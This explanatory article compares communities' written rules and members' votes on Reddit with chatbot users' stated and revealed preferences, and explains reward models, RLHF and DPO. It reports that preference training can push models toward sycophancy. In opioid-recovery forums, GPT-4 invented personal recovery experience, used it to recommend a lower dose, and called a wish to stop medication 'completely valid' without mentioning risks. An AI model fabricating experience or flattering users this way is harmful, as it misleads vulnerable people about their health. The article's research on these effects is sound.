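# Implicit and explicit preferences: what people's votes and chat behaviour show that their words do not

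## What is the difference between an explicit and an implicit preference?

An explicit preference is one that a person has put into words, while an implicit preference is one that guides their choices but that they haven't put into words. Suppose a history forum's rules require members to be civil and cite sources, and a newcomer asks why the Roman Republic fell. One member spends forty minutes writing an answer with references and gets 15 upvotes. Another posts a confident one-line joke about Julius Caesar and gets 400. When members vote, they seem to apply a standard that the rules don't state.

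The vote count alone doesn't show what the members want, because it fits several explanations. They may value humour more than the rules admit. They may have upvoted the joke against their better judgement, or out of a habit of upvoting anything that makes them smile. The joke was also posted more than half an hour before the careful answer, when the thread may have had most of its readers, so it could have won because more people saw it.

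The forum is invented, but its civility rule is ordinary. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traced the rules of communities on Reddit, a large site of user-run discussion forums, from 2011 to 2023. The most common pattern, found in 634 communities, was to adopt a basic rule against harassment early and rarely depart from it. Votes also matter outside the forum, because companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on records of what people wrote and approved. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), prepared before it sold shares to the public, Reddit calls its content "a foundational part" of the training of many leading models.

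### The signal and the standard behind it

"Explicit" and "implicit" can describe either the signal a person gives or the standard behind it, and these two uses are easy to confuse.

Explicit feedback is an act that a person means as a judgement, such as an upvote, a thumbs-down or a rating, with or without a stated reason. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the person does not mean as a judgement but that someone else uses as one, such as rephrasing a request, keeping an edit or reading on. The terms come from research on search engines. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) distinguishes the two by purpose, because people who give implicit feedback are doing a task of their own and may not know that a system treats their actions as assessments.

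Neither definition requires the person to be able to explain the judgement. Someone who clicks the up arrow under the Caesar joke means to approve of it, so the click is explicit feedback. But the vote doesn't record a reason, and the voter may never have put one into words. An upvote is therefore explicit feedback that often expresses an implicit preference.

| Signal | Does the person mean it as a judgement? | Is the standard in words? | What else could produce it |
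|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Yes, on a whole class of posts | Yes | A moderator copied it from another forum |
| Survey answer | Yes | Yes, as far as the question reaches | A wish to sound respectable |
| Upvote | Yes (explicit feedback) | Usually not | Habit, or the comment's place on the page |
| Thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply | Yes (explicit feedback) | Only if the user adds a comment | Annoyance with the product as a whole |
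| Rephrased request | No (implicit feedback) | Sometimes | The user's first wording was unclear |
| Viewing time | No (implicit feedback) | No | Difficult text, or a phone left on a table |

A rephrased request can be an implicit signal even when it states the user's standard explicitly. A user who asks a chatbot for a summary, gets six paragraphs and types "shorter" is trying to get a summary, not to grade the reply, but the word still states the standard. Other rewordings don't, so a system has to guess. The search agent in *Enhancement of Subjective Content Descriptions by using Human Feedback* (2024) treats a new query straight after an answer as a sign that the user saw nothing relevant in that answer.

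Developers guess at preferences from behaviour because users rarely give deliberate judgements. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) reports that only a very small fraction of a search engine's users sent explicit feedback on its answers, and uses clicks and reading time instead. Clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits are all forms of engagement, or measurable use. Engagement is plentiful but only loosely tied to what people like. According to *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020), researchers have used viewing time to narrow the gap between what people click and what they prefer, but the kind of item and the setting also easily affect such signals.

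People also learn that a system is tracking their behaviour. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 34 active users of platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some deliberately skipped videos fast, or clicked on posts to get more of the same kind, because they expected the algorithm to respond. The paper calls this "intentional implicit feedback". It also classes a "like" as implicit, because the platform only infers a taste from it. If feedback is classified by what the person means to communicate, a like or an upvote given in approval is explicit, and so is a skip meant to influence the algorithm, even though the platform records it the same way as a skip out of boredom.

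### Stated, revealed and endorsed preferences

A stated preference is what a person or community says it wants, in a survey, a rule or an instruction. A revealed preference is what an observer infers people want from their choices. That inference can be mistaken, so a revealed preference may not match the chooser's implicit preference.

Revealed preference began in economics. Economists had explained purchases by utility, the buyer's satisfaction, which nobody could measure directly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that needed only prices and purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for the first. A consistent shopper will then never buy the second basket when the first is affordable. Critics dispute how much a choice alone can show about what someone values.

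Samuelson's reasoning requires knowing what else the chooser could have had. For a shopper, this can be worked out from their budget and the prices. On a forum it is often unclear. A member who upvoted a joke may never have scrolled down to a sourced answer, in which case the vote does not show which of the two they preferred.

An endorsed preference is one the person would stand by after reflection. It may differ from what they say or what they do. Someone might say they want to sleep by eleven but scroll until one. They have stated one preference and revealed another, and on reflection they would probably endorse the earlier bedtime. But people can also reject their stated preference on reflection. A forum member might tell a survey that sources matter most because that seems the proper answer, then admit after some thought that they visit for the jokes and get their history from books.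 To find out which preference the members endorse, someone would have to ask them about the conflict.

### Votes and rules on Reddit

Much of the evidence on unspoken preferences comes from Reddit, because the site records both written rules and votes. Reddit counts more than 100,000 active subreddits, which are communities with their own topics, moderators and written rules.

Every post and comment starts with one upvote. Each registered user can then anonymously vote it up or down once. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, so a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8. A post with 504 upvotes and 496 downvotes has the same score, even though its 1,000 voters were almost evenly split and most of the first post's 16 voters upvoted it. Sorting by "controversial" brings up posts like the second, with many votes in both directions.

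Scores then affect what people see. *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of two posts with a score of 8, one half an hour old and the other an hour old. The newer one appears higher on the page. The Pew Research Center explains that comments with the highest scores come first by default, and that comments with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on the reader's settings. A comment that gets a few early upvotes therefore moves up, where more people see it and can vote on it, so its final score reflects both how much readers liked it and how many saw it.

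The arrows also have an official meaning that voters can ignore. The technology site MakeUseOf's guide to Reddit etiquette tells users to downvote only low-quality, off-topic or out-of-place content, and never to show disagreement. But a downvote given in disagreement looks the same as one given for spam.

Behaviour other than voting also shapes the site. Reddit's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2024, describes retraining the system that ranks the home feed on more data about users. It also reports a 30 per cent rise in "Good Visits", which Reddit defines as a user spending more than 30 seconds on a post. This measure is implicit feedback, and it counts a visit as good whether the reader was absorbed, appalled or confused.

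Volunteer moderators write the rules for each subreddit, under a site-wide policy, and can remove whatever breaks them. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) notes that moderators often display the rules at the side of the main page and can automate some enforcement with a program called AutoModerator. Leibmann and Weld (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities. Rules mostly determine what may stay on the page, but votes decide its ranking, so a polite joke that breaks no rule can appear above the contributions the rules were meant to encourage.

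Even a written rule leaves part of its standard unwritten. Reddit's AutoModerator looks for particular words and patterns, so it misses posts that follow a rule's wording but violate its purpose. Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that Reddit has tested an optional tool in more than 700 communities. The tool uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a rule, so the model has to infer what the rule's author left out. Moderators choose whether the tool flags or removes such posts.

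An implicit norm is an unwritten expectation that a community enforces through approval and disapproval. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, writes in the company's share prospectus that each subreddit has "both written and unwritten rules". Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, looked for written and unwritten norms in five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. They took the written norms from the communities' 42 listed rules, which covered matters such as anonymity and prescriptive advice. To find the unwritten norms, they chose 50 posts whose comments differed widely in score and took one high-scoring and one low-scoring comment from each. Two coders with experience in substance-use research then worked out why members might have preferred one comment in each pair to the other, and a third expert reviewed their lists.

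The researchers compared only comments posted at around the same time, which removes much of the advantage of being posted early. But the norms on the final list are still the coders' interpretations, in the coders' own words, and the voters never confirmed them.

### How a language model learns from preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage fluently, but the continuation may not help someone who has asked a question. Developers therefore train it further on people's preferences.

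The usual raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. A paid worker may have compared them, or a chatbot's user may have picked one. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a model that predicts how much people will like a response. It gives each response a number, r, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two of these numbers into a prediction:

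P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the reward model gives the sourced answer about Rome a reward of 2.0 and the joke a reward of 1.0, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the sourced answer about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. The prediction depends only on the difference, so rewards of 12 and 11 lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1.

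Training compares these predictions with the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose the sourced answer, the penalty is 0.31. If they chose the joke, it is 1.31, and training adjusts the model so that jokes like that one score higher and answers like the sourced one score lower.

The formula does not include people's reasons for choosing an answer. A figure of 0.73 could come from readers who all waver between the two answers, or from a public in which 73 per cent always want sources and 27 per cent always want the joke. A win for the joke is also recorded the same way whether people chose it out of habit, because it was well timed, or because they thought it over and liked it better.

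In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because without one, training tends to produce strange text that scores well but people dislike. OpenAI used this method in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

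Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, making each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but calculates the reward from how much more probable a response has become than it was under the original model.

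With either method, the model learns from the responses people chose in the pairs, even if those people would say they wanted something else. If they ask for accuracy but tend to pick the response that agrees with them, training will favour agreement. This can lead to sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

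## How far do communities' written rules differ from what members upvote?

On Reddit, written rules and votes differ mostly in what they cover. Rules tend to forbid things such as abuse, spam and off-topic posts. Members also use votes to reward qualities that few rules mention, such as readable writing and a subject that many people can discuss. Researchers have documented few clear cases of members regularly upvoting what their community's rules forbid.

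When members upvote jokes on a forum that has no rule about them, their votes show a preference that the rules left out. This is different from a conflict between the community's stated and revealed preferences, which occurs when the forum bans jokes and members upvote them anyway.

### What the rules cover

Leibmann and Weld took their 67,545 rules from archived copies of subreddits' front pages, saved between April 2018 and December 2023. These communities accounted for about two-thirds of all activity on Reddit, and the median community had seven rules. Two researchers defined categories, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, sorted the rules into them.

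About 90 per cent of communities had a rule on what posts may contain, 75 per cent had one on spam or low-quality material, and 72 per cent had one on respect for others. Only 3.6 per cent had a rule that mentioned voting, scores or karma, which is Reddit's tally of the votes a user has received. Almost every community therefore leaves its members to decide what deserves an upvote.

The researchers also recorded each rule's tone. The collection has 40,448 restrictive rules, which tell members what not to do ("Don't be mean"), and 17,621 prescriptive rules, which tell them what to do ("Be nice"). Even the prescriptive rules often give a writer little help. "Be nice", for example, doesn't explain how to write a post that people will want to read.

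### What moderators removed without a written rule

Early work on unwritten norms looked at what moderators deleted. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits removed between May 2016 and March 2017. They trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's removals, then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to predict which subreddits' moderators would have removed it. They grouped subreddits with similar predictions, and three annotators read sample comments from each group and named the norm the comments seemed to break.

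The annotators named eight norms that held almost everywhere, including bans on personal attacks and on racist or homophobic slurs. Another 21 norms held in groups of subreddits, and 15 held in only one subreddit each. In one group of 22 heavily moderated communities, including r/science and r/AskHistorians, moderators removed attempts at humour. Moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that linked to Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule forbade them. Several communities removed comments that only said thank you, perhaps because they add nothing for other readers.

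Removals show what moderators reject, which may differ from what members dislike. The names of the norms are also guesses by outside annotators, who couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined. Some of their labels are debatable. Their example of "excessive hedging" is a comment telling someone that they may have misread what other people meant, which a moderator could just as well have removed for being argumentative.

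Some apparent hidden norms are ordinary rules, strictly enforced. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) compared ChatGPT with models trained on moderators' past decisions, and found that the trained models outperformed ChatGPT most in r/fantasyfootball and r/Games. In r/Games, place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" made a predicted removal unusually likely, which the paper attributes to the community's strict policing of off-topic comments.

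### Which posts earn votes

In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) tried to find out which features of a post's wording cause members to upvote it. They used 11 million posts made from May to September 2020 in the 100 subreddits whose members gave the most "gold", a mark of approval that cost the giver money.

The researchers counted a post as highly upvoted if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. They compared these posts with others from the same subreddit and day whose scores were in the bottom half. This gave them about 813,000 posts to analyse.

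A well-known author may get votes whatever they write, so the researchers estimated each post's chance of success without looking at its text. They used the age of the author's account and the author's record over two weeks in May: how often they posted, how often moderators removed their posts, and what scores and awards they usually got. Within each subreddit, they then compared posts with similar estimated chances. A statistical model estimated how more than 100 features of the text changed the odds of a high score, adjusting for the day and hour of posting.

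The results are odds ratios. A post with a 25 per cent chance of a high score has odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333. An odds ratio of 1.43 raises the odds to 0.477, a chance of about 32 per cent. A ratio of 0.71 lowers the chance from 25 per cent to about 19 per cent. Each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature. The standard deviation measures how much posts typically vary in that feature.

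| Feature of the post | High score | Award | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad discussion prompt, as opposed to a narrow request for help | 1.43 | 1.15 | – |
| Readability | 1.40 | – | – |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 0.81 | – |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | – | – |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 0.98 | – |
| Adverbs, such as "really" | 1.05 | 0.98 | – |
| Words about money | – | 1.03 | 1.04 |
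| Words about sadness | 1.01 | – | 1.06 |
| Words about power | – | – | 0.94 |

A dash means that Goyal and colleagues list no statistically reliable effect. Discussion prompts, readability and questions have the largest effects on score. Toxicity and hedging have much smaller effects; either would lower a 25 per cent chance to about 24 per cent. With so many posts, the model can detect effects that an individual writer would never notice.

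Software turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a statistical method found the ten main ways in which those lists varied. The researchers then read the 30 posts at each extreme to work out what each kind of variation meant, and checked their reading with GPT-5. They named one of the extremes "broad discussion prompt", but nobody labelled individual posts as discussion prompts or requests for help.

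Discussion prompts can do well even though posts full of questions do badly, because a post can invite an argument without asking anything, for example by claiming that most film sequels beat the original. The model also estimates each feature's effect while holding the others constant.

A request for help can score low even if members don't object to it, because readers who don't know the answer may scroll past and those who do may reply without voting. Goyal and colleagues point out that someone with a technical problem may need to write the sort of post that earns few votes. An observer who treated scores as a ranking of what members value would put helping that person near the bottom.

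New users, whose accounts were less than 90 days old, had 6 per cent lower odds of a high score than established users, even after the adjustments. They also gained more from clear writing, with an odds ratio for readability of 1.65, compared with 1.40 for established users.

The researchers call these effects causal, which assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both a post's wording and its votes after they adjust for the author's record, the community and the time. They can't test this assumption, and pictures could violate it because the study analysed only text. A post with a striking photo and a short, simple title may get thousands of votes for the image, which would make simple wording look more effective than it is. The researchers calculated that a hidden factor would have to be stronger than any they had measured to cancel the main effects, though they accept that weaker results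 are more fragile.

The posts are also from five months of 2020. The estimated effects were similar in the two halves of that period (correlation 0.76), but this can't show whether the same wording earns votes in 2026.

### What members paid to reward

In 2020, members could also buy awards and gold for posts they liked, which suggests stronger approval than a free upvote. Discussion prompts still helped with awards and questions still hurt, but both effects were smaller than on score. A positive tone helped a little with awards (odds ratio 1.04) but had no reliable effect on score. Posts that mentioned money did better with both awards and gold, and posts expressing sadness were more likely to get gold.

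Goyal and colleagues conclude that free votes and paid awards express different kinds of community value. Adverbs fit that conclusion, since they raise the odds of a high score but lower the odds of an award. Many of the other differences may reflect a shortage of data. The researchers had 283,000 posts for awards and only 54,000 for gold, so an effect of the same size would be harder to detect for gold. People may also buy an award to be seen giving it, or out of sympathy for someone having a bad time.

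### What the rules leave out

Goyal and colleagues compared votes with rules in five subreddits: r/pcmasterrace, r/worldnews, r/DnD, r/gtaonline and r/unpopularopinion. They checked each rule for ten features that their analysis had linked to votes, such as readability, explanations of cause and the use of numbers.

The rules mostly covered what members may post, how to format it and how to behave. Advice on writing rarely went beyond titles and basic formatting. r/worldnews bans misleading titles and words in capitals, and r/DnD asks for at least 400 characters of description with an image. The rules had almost nothing on numbers, comparisons or explaining causes. None of the five sets of rules included advice for first-time posters on writing something that members would like.

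The researchers call this a "policy-practice gap". The gap is real, but the audit may overstate it. They chose these five communities because their models predicted votes especially well there, so members' tastes may be unusually consistent. Some of the missing advice would hardly be worth a rule. Using more numbers, for example, raised the odds of a high score by only 2 per cent. Moderators also write rules partly to justify removing content, and few would want to delete a post for being dull.

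### Measuring a norm as a curve

A list of features that earn votes can't show how much of each feature a community wants. A forum might like a little sarcasm but dislike a lot of it. In 1966 the social psychologist Jay Jackson proposed the return potential model, which represents a norm as a curve. The horizontal axis is how much of a behaviour someone displays, and the vertical axis is how much approval or disapproval they can expect. For speaking in a meeting, the curve might start low at silence, rise for a few remarks, and drop when someone keeps talking. The peak of the curve, where approval is highest, is called the "point of maximum return".

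*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated such curves for 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. It used comments from 2019 to 2023 and covered six dimensions: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length.

The researchers first measured how much of each quality a comment had. For formality, they had GPT-4 pick the more formal of two comments, then trained a smaller model to make the same choices. A comment's formality score was based on how often it won such comparisons. They measured length by counting characters.

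Next they trained a predictor of approval for each subreddit, using real comments and their scores. It estimated a comment's score from the comment itself, the title of the post and the time. Given two real comments, it picked the higher-scoring one about 74 per cent of the time.

Formal and casual comments differ in more than formality, so the researchers had another language model, Llama 3, write five versions of each comment, ranging for instance from very casual to very formal, while keeping the content the same. They discarded about a third of the rewrites for poor quality. The approval predictor then scored the original and each rewrite as if both had appeared under the same post at the same time.

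The paper illustrates this with the comment "ty!", rewritten more formally as "thank you". The rewrite raises the comment's formality score from 0.2 to 0.4 and its predicted approval from 2 to 5. Both versions express gratitude, so the method attributes the 3-point rise in approval to the 0.2 rise in formality. Averaging such comparisons over many comments produces the curve.

The example also shows how hard it is to change only a comment's formality. "Thank you" is three times as long as "ty!", so some of the extra approval could be for length. No one voted on the rewrite, so the 5 is a prediction. People familiar with the topics reviewed a sample and judged 91 per cent of the original comments suitable for the subreddit, but only 71 per cent of the rewrites. A curve for formality can also miss a more basic norm. In the removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied, moderators of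 some subreddits, including r/askscience, deleted comments that only gave thanks, however formal they were.

The method is most informative for communities that share a subject. Members of r/askscience answer scientific questions seriously, while r/shittyaskscience is a parody of it. Park and colleagues found that r/askscience had a much stronger preference for supportive comments, and that its predicted approval was highest for serious ones. Comparing only real comments would have worked poorly, because most comments in the parody are sarcastic and most in the original are serious.

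The researchers also found that what communities approved of changed over time. In 2021, members unhappy with the culture of r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky share trading, founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. Members of the new forum came to approve more of supportive comments and less of humour, while the original forum moved the other way. In r/democrats and r/republican, approval of both humour and supportiveness rose around the 2020 US presidential election and then fell until 2023.

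Written rules change more slowly than what members upvote. The sets of rules that Leibmann and Weld tracked lasted 378 days on average before someone edited them. A gap between rules and votes may therefore open simply because members' tastes have changed.

### Rules and scores in opioid-recovery forums

Mittal and colleagues compared the two sources of norms most directly, in their five opioid-recovery subreddits. They started with 42 written rules and set aside those about asking for help, posting images or restricting access. Two researchers sorted the rest into six norms for people who reply: avoid prescriptive advice, stay on topic, respect anonymity, combat stigma, don't help people trade money or drugs, and don't advertise.

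Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring comments produced a list of norms with more about tone and experience. High-scoring replies often acknowledged the person's struggle, offered hope or described the writer's own recovery. In one, someone who ran a clinic explained without judgement why a relapse shouldn't end a patient's treatment. A low-scoring reply told someone that needing medication for years was a weakness. The coders knew which comment had scored higher when they explained the difference, so they could easily have found a reason after the fact. But a review of 61 research articles on online health communities supported most of the norms they inferred.

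The researchers then had GPT-4 reply to 17,341 posts from these forums and used Llama 3 to judge whether each reply met each norm. The table shows a selection.

| Norm for replies | In the written rules? | Inferred from scores? | GPT-4 replies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't advertise | Yes | No | 99% |
| Respect anonymity | Yes | No | 94% |
| Combat stigma | Yes | Yes | 71% |
| Avoid prescriptive advice | Yes | Yes | 65% |
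| Give the kind of support the person needs | Yes | Yes | About 60% |
| Use the community's own terms | No | Yes | 80% |
| Acknowledge the person's struggle | No | Yes | 75% |
| Offer hope | No | Yes | 60% |
| Share lived experience | No | Yes | 30% |
| Cite sources | No | Yes | 5% |

Three norms appear on both lists, and none of the others conflict. The rules set limits on replies, while the scores show more of what members want from them.

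GPT-4 did best at following rules against advertising and revealing identities. Mittal and colleagues suggest that these written rules probably appeared in its training data. But they are also easy to follow, since replying to someone in withdrawal rarely calls for advertising. The model did much worse at avoiding prescriptive advice, which is also a written rule. The version tested dates from 2023, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots.

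Three researchers with clinical expertise then read 50 of the replies and found that following a norm could do harm. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself", referring to Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction. That fits the norm of sharing lived experience, but GPT-4 invented the experience. Another reply used a made-up personal history to recommend a lower dose. The experts warned that readers may trust such advice because it seems to come from someone with the same experience.

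Acknowledging people's feelings also caused problems. When one person wanted to stop their medication, GPT-4 called the feeling "completely valid" and didn't mention the risks. Using the community's own terms led it to use words such as "addicts" and "clean", which the US National Institute on Drug Abuse lists as stigmatising. Members may use these words jokingly about themselves, but they read differently in a machine's answer.

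Members who upvote a recovery story presumably assume that it is true and that a person lived it. The score doesn't show whether either assumption is correct, so a model that only imitated highly upvoted comments could learn to make up stories.

### Where votes and rules agree

Votes and rules agree most clearly on civility. Most communities have a rule about respect, and toxic posts had lower odds of a high score. All the subreddits that Park and colleagues examined preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, though some only mildly. Members of r/askscience preferred serious answers, which matches its written ban on memes and jokes. In the opioid-recovery forums, both the rules and the votes discouraged stigma and prescriptive advice.

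Other matches between rules and votes are looser. Park and colleagues found that political subreddits disliked very casual comments, and they connect this with rules against trolling and spam. But a comment's formality doesn't reliably show whether its writer is sincere or trolling.

Votes also partly match what people say in surveys. Goyal and colleagues compared their results with two earlier surveys. In one, of 212 Reddit users, about half of the values people mentioned concerned the quality of content, which fits the finding that members upvote clear writing. In the other, of 115 moderators, 46 per cent wanted to encourage kind or civil behaviour and 23 per cent wanted participation and discussion. Votes matched the moderators' wish for civility but only partly matched their wish for discussion, because broad prompts did well while posts made up largely of questions did not.

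Moderation may make this agreement look stronger than it is. If a moderator deletes a forbidden joke within minutes, it can't collect 400 upvotes, so it never shows up as a popular post that broke the rules. Deleting the most abusive posts would also leave voters with less toxicity to punish, which may be one reason toxicity's measured effect is so small.

Many comments that break the rules stay up, however. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators removed only about one in twenty comments that violated widely shared norms in 2016, and about one in ten in 2020. Personal attacks were the most common violation. Comparing the scores of the surviving violations with those of ordinary comments in the same threads would test more directly whether members upvote what their rules forbid.

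## How far do chatbot users' choices differ from what they say they want?

Chatbot users mostly say they want accurate, helpful and safe answers. When they compare answers, they also favour length, bulleted lists and a willingness to do whatever they ask, qualities that surveys seldom cover. These choices can be consistent with what users say they want, since someone may pick a longer answer because it seems more informative. Most studies also compare one group's statements with another group's choices. The few that compare the same people's survey responses and choices find that someone's broad priorities barely help to predict which answer they will prefer.

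### What people say they want

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset that links what people said about AI in a survey with how they then rated chatbots. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants rated the importance of various qualities on a slider from 0 to 100. Almost everyone wanted factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which each averaged between 86 and 89. Participants disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which averaged 54, with answers spread widely on either side.

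Participants also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values people mentioned. Nearly half (49 per cent) asked for truthfulness. The next most common requests were for a friendly or caring manner (23 per cent), politeness (22 per cent) and protection from harm (21 per cent), while 18 per cent didn't want the AI to be biased or to influence their opinions.

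People who asked for truthfulness didn't always mean the same thing. Most wanted facts or accuracy. Among those who went further, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, while others wanted cited sources or the consensus of experts. A few wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. One participant asked a chatbot about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda.

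Users disagreed about some of the things they wanted. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 per cent wanted it and 33 per cent didn't. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say or help with), 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent objected.

Many wishes also came with conditions. One person wrote that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". If that person later votes for a chatty reply, we would need to know whether they had asked for one to tell if the vote contradicts the wish. The survey encouraged such conditions by asking people how the AI should adapt to different settings.

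These answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. People may not mention politeness if they take it for granted. Two coders agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also left out detailed requests about style, such as brevity, where people's choices are most revealing.

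### How to find out what voters reward

A reward model can predict which of two responses people will choose, but its developers can't easily tell what the prediction depends on. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find the features associated with being chosen, without having to guess them in advance.

Suppose a user asks why the Roman Republic fell. Response A is a bulleted list of causes and response B is a paragraph. Software turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting B's numbers from A's gives a list that represents how the two responses differ, but a person couldn't tell what the difference is by reading the numbers.

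The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each list of differences from 32 features. It can use only about four features per pair, which helps make the features distinct and recognisable. For the Rome pair, one active feature might correspond to bulleted lists. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it, negative if B has more, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that way.

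At this point the features have no names. GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the second model's judgements correlate with the feature's values.

The votes come in only at the last step. For each feature, the researchers fit this equation:

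P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is how many more words A has than B. β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning, and γ does the same for length. Including length matters because people often choose longer responses. Without the length term, bulleted lists might look popular only because they tend to be long.

The researchers convert β into the gap between a response's win rate when it has more of the feature than its rival and its win rate when it has less. A gap of 20 points means that, when two responses are equally long, the one with more of the feature wins about 60 per cent of the time.

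With about four active features per pair, this method achieved 67 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. But it finds correlations, so a feature may be associated with winning without causing it.

### What voters rewarded

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with one correct answer, such as maths problems. One was Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Another paired Reddit comments so that the winner had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser. HH-RLHF contains choices made by crowdworkers hired by the AI company Anthropic. In Community Alignment, annotators chose among four responses that a single model had written to reflect different values.

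| Dataset | Feature of the response | Gap in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
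| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |

People in almost every dataset preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences varied between datasets. Arena and Reddit voters liked jokes and informal language, while the paid annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Reddit voters liked definitive answers, but PRISM participants gave lower ratings to firm opinions.

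The paid annotators and the volunteers were also reading different things, so these contrasts don't prove that the two groups have different values. PRISM participants were told to raise contentious subjects, and readers who enjoy a joke in a thread about cooking may not want one in an answer about abortion.

The penalty for refusals on Arena is the largest in the table. A refusal wins about 35 per cent of the time against a response of the same length that complies. When the researchers read the pairs with the highest values, they found models correctly refusing toxic requests while the other models often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response.

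This doesn't necessarily contradict the 21 per cent of PRISM participants who asked for protection from harm, because the voters on Arena were different people and each was judging an answer to their own request. Someone who asks for a sexual story will probably vote for the model that writes one. The same person might still want a chatbot to refuse other people's dangerous requests, but the vote doesn't record that.

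In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a gap of −34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators seem to have been rejecting a digression rather than environmental concerns, especially as 75 per cent of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn to penalise environmental concerns even where they are relevant.

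Averages also hide minority preferences. Community Alignment annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Annotators were more divided on this than on any other feature.

### Choices depend on the alternatives

People choosing between two chatbot responses can express a preference only about something that differs between them. If two answers about Rome are both accurate, choosing one can't show whether the reader cares about accuracy. Movva and colleagues therefore separate the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones people express in it. What a dataset can measure depends on how the developers produced the responses, so they can check it before paying anyone to choose.

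PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to talk about their values, but the responses they offered let people show different preferences. PRISM's responses came from 21 models that differed in tone, style and whether they would discuss a subject at all, so the choices mostly concern those things. Community Alignment used a single model that wrote in a fairly consistent style but varied the content, for instance by recommending luxury or budget options. Its annotators could therefore show whether they preferred luxury, but they had less opportunity to show whether they preferred a formal tone.

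### Can people explain their choices?

Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose a response. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of these explanations, which had not been given to the autoencoder, and had a language model check each one against the four features active in the pair of responses. The explanation matched at least one feature in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

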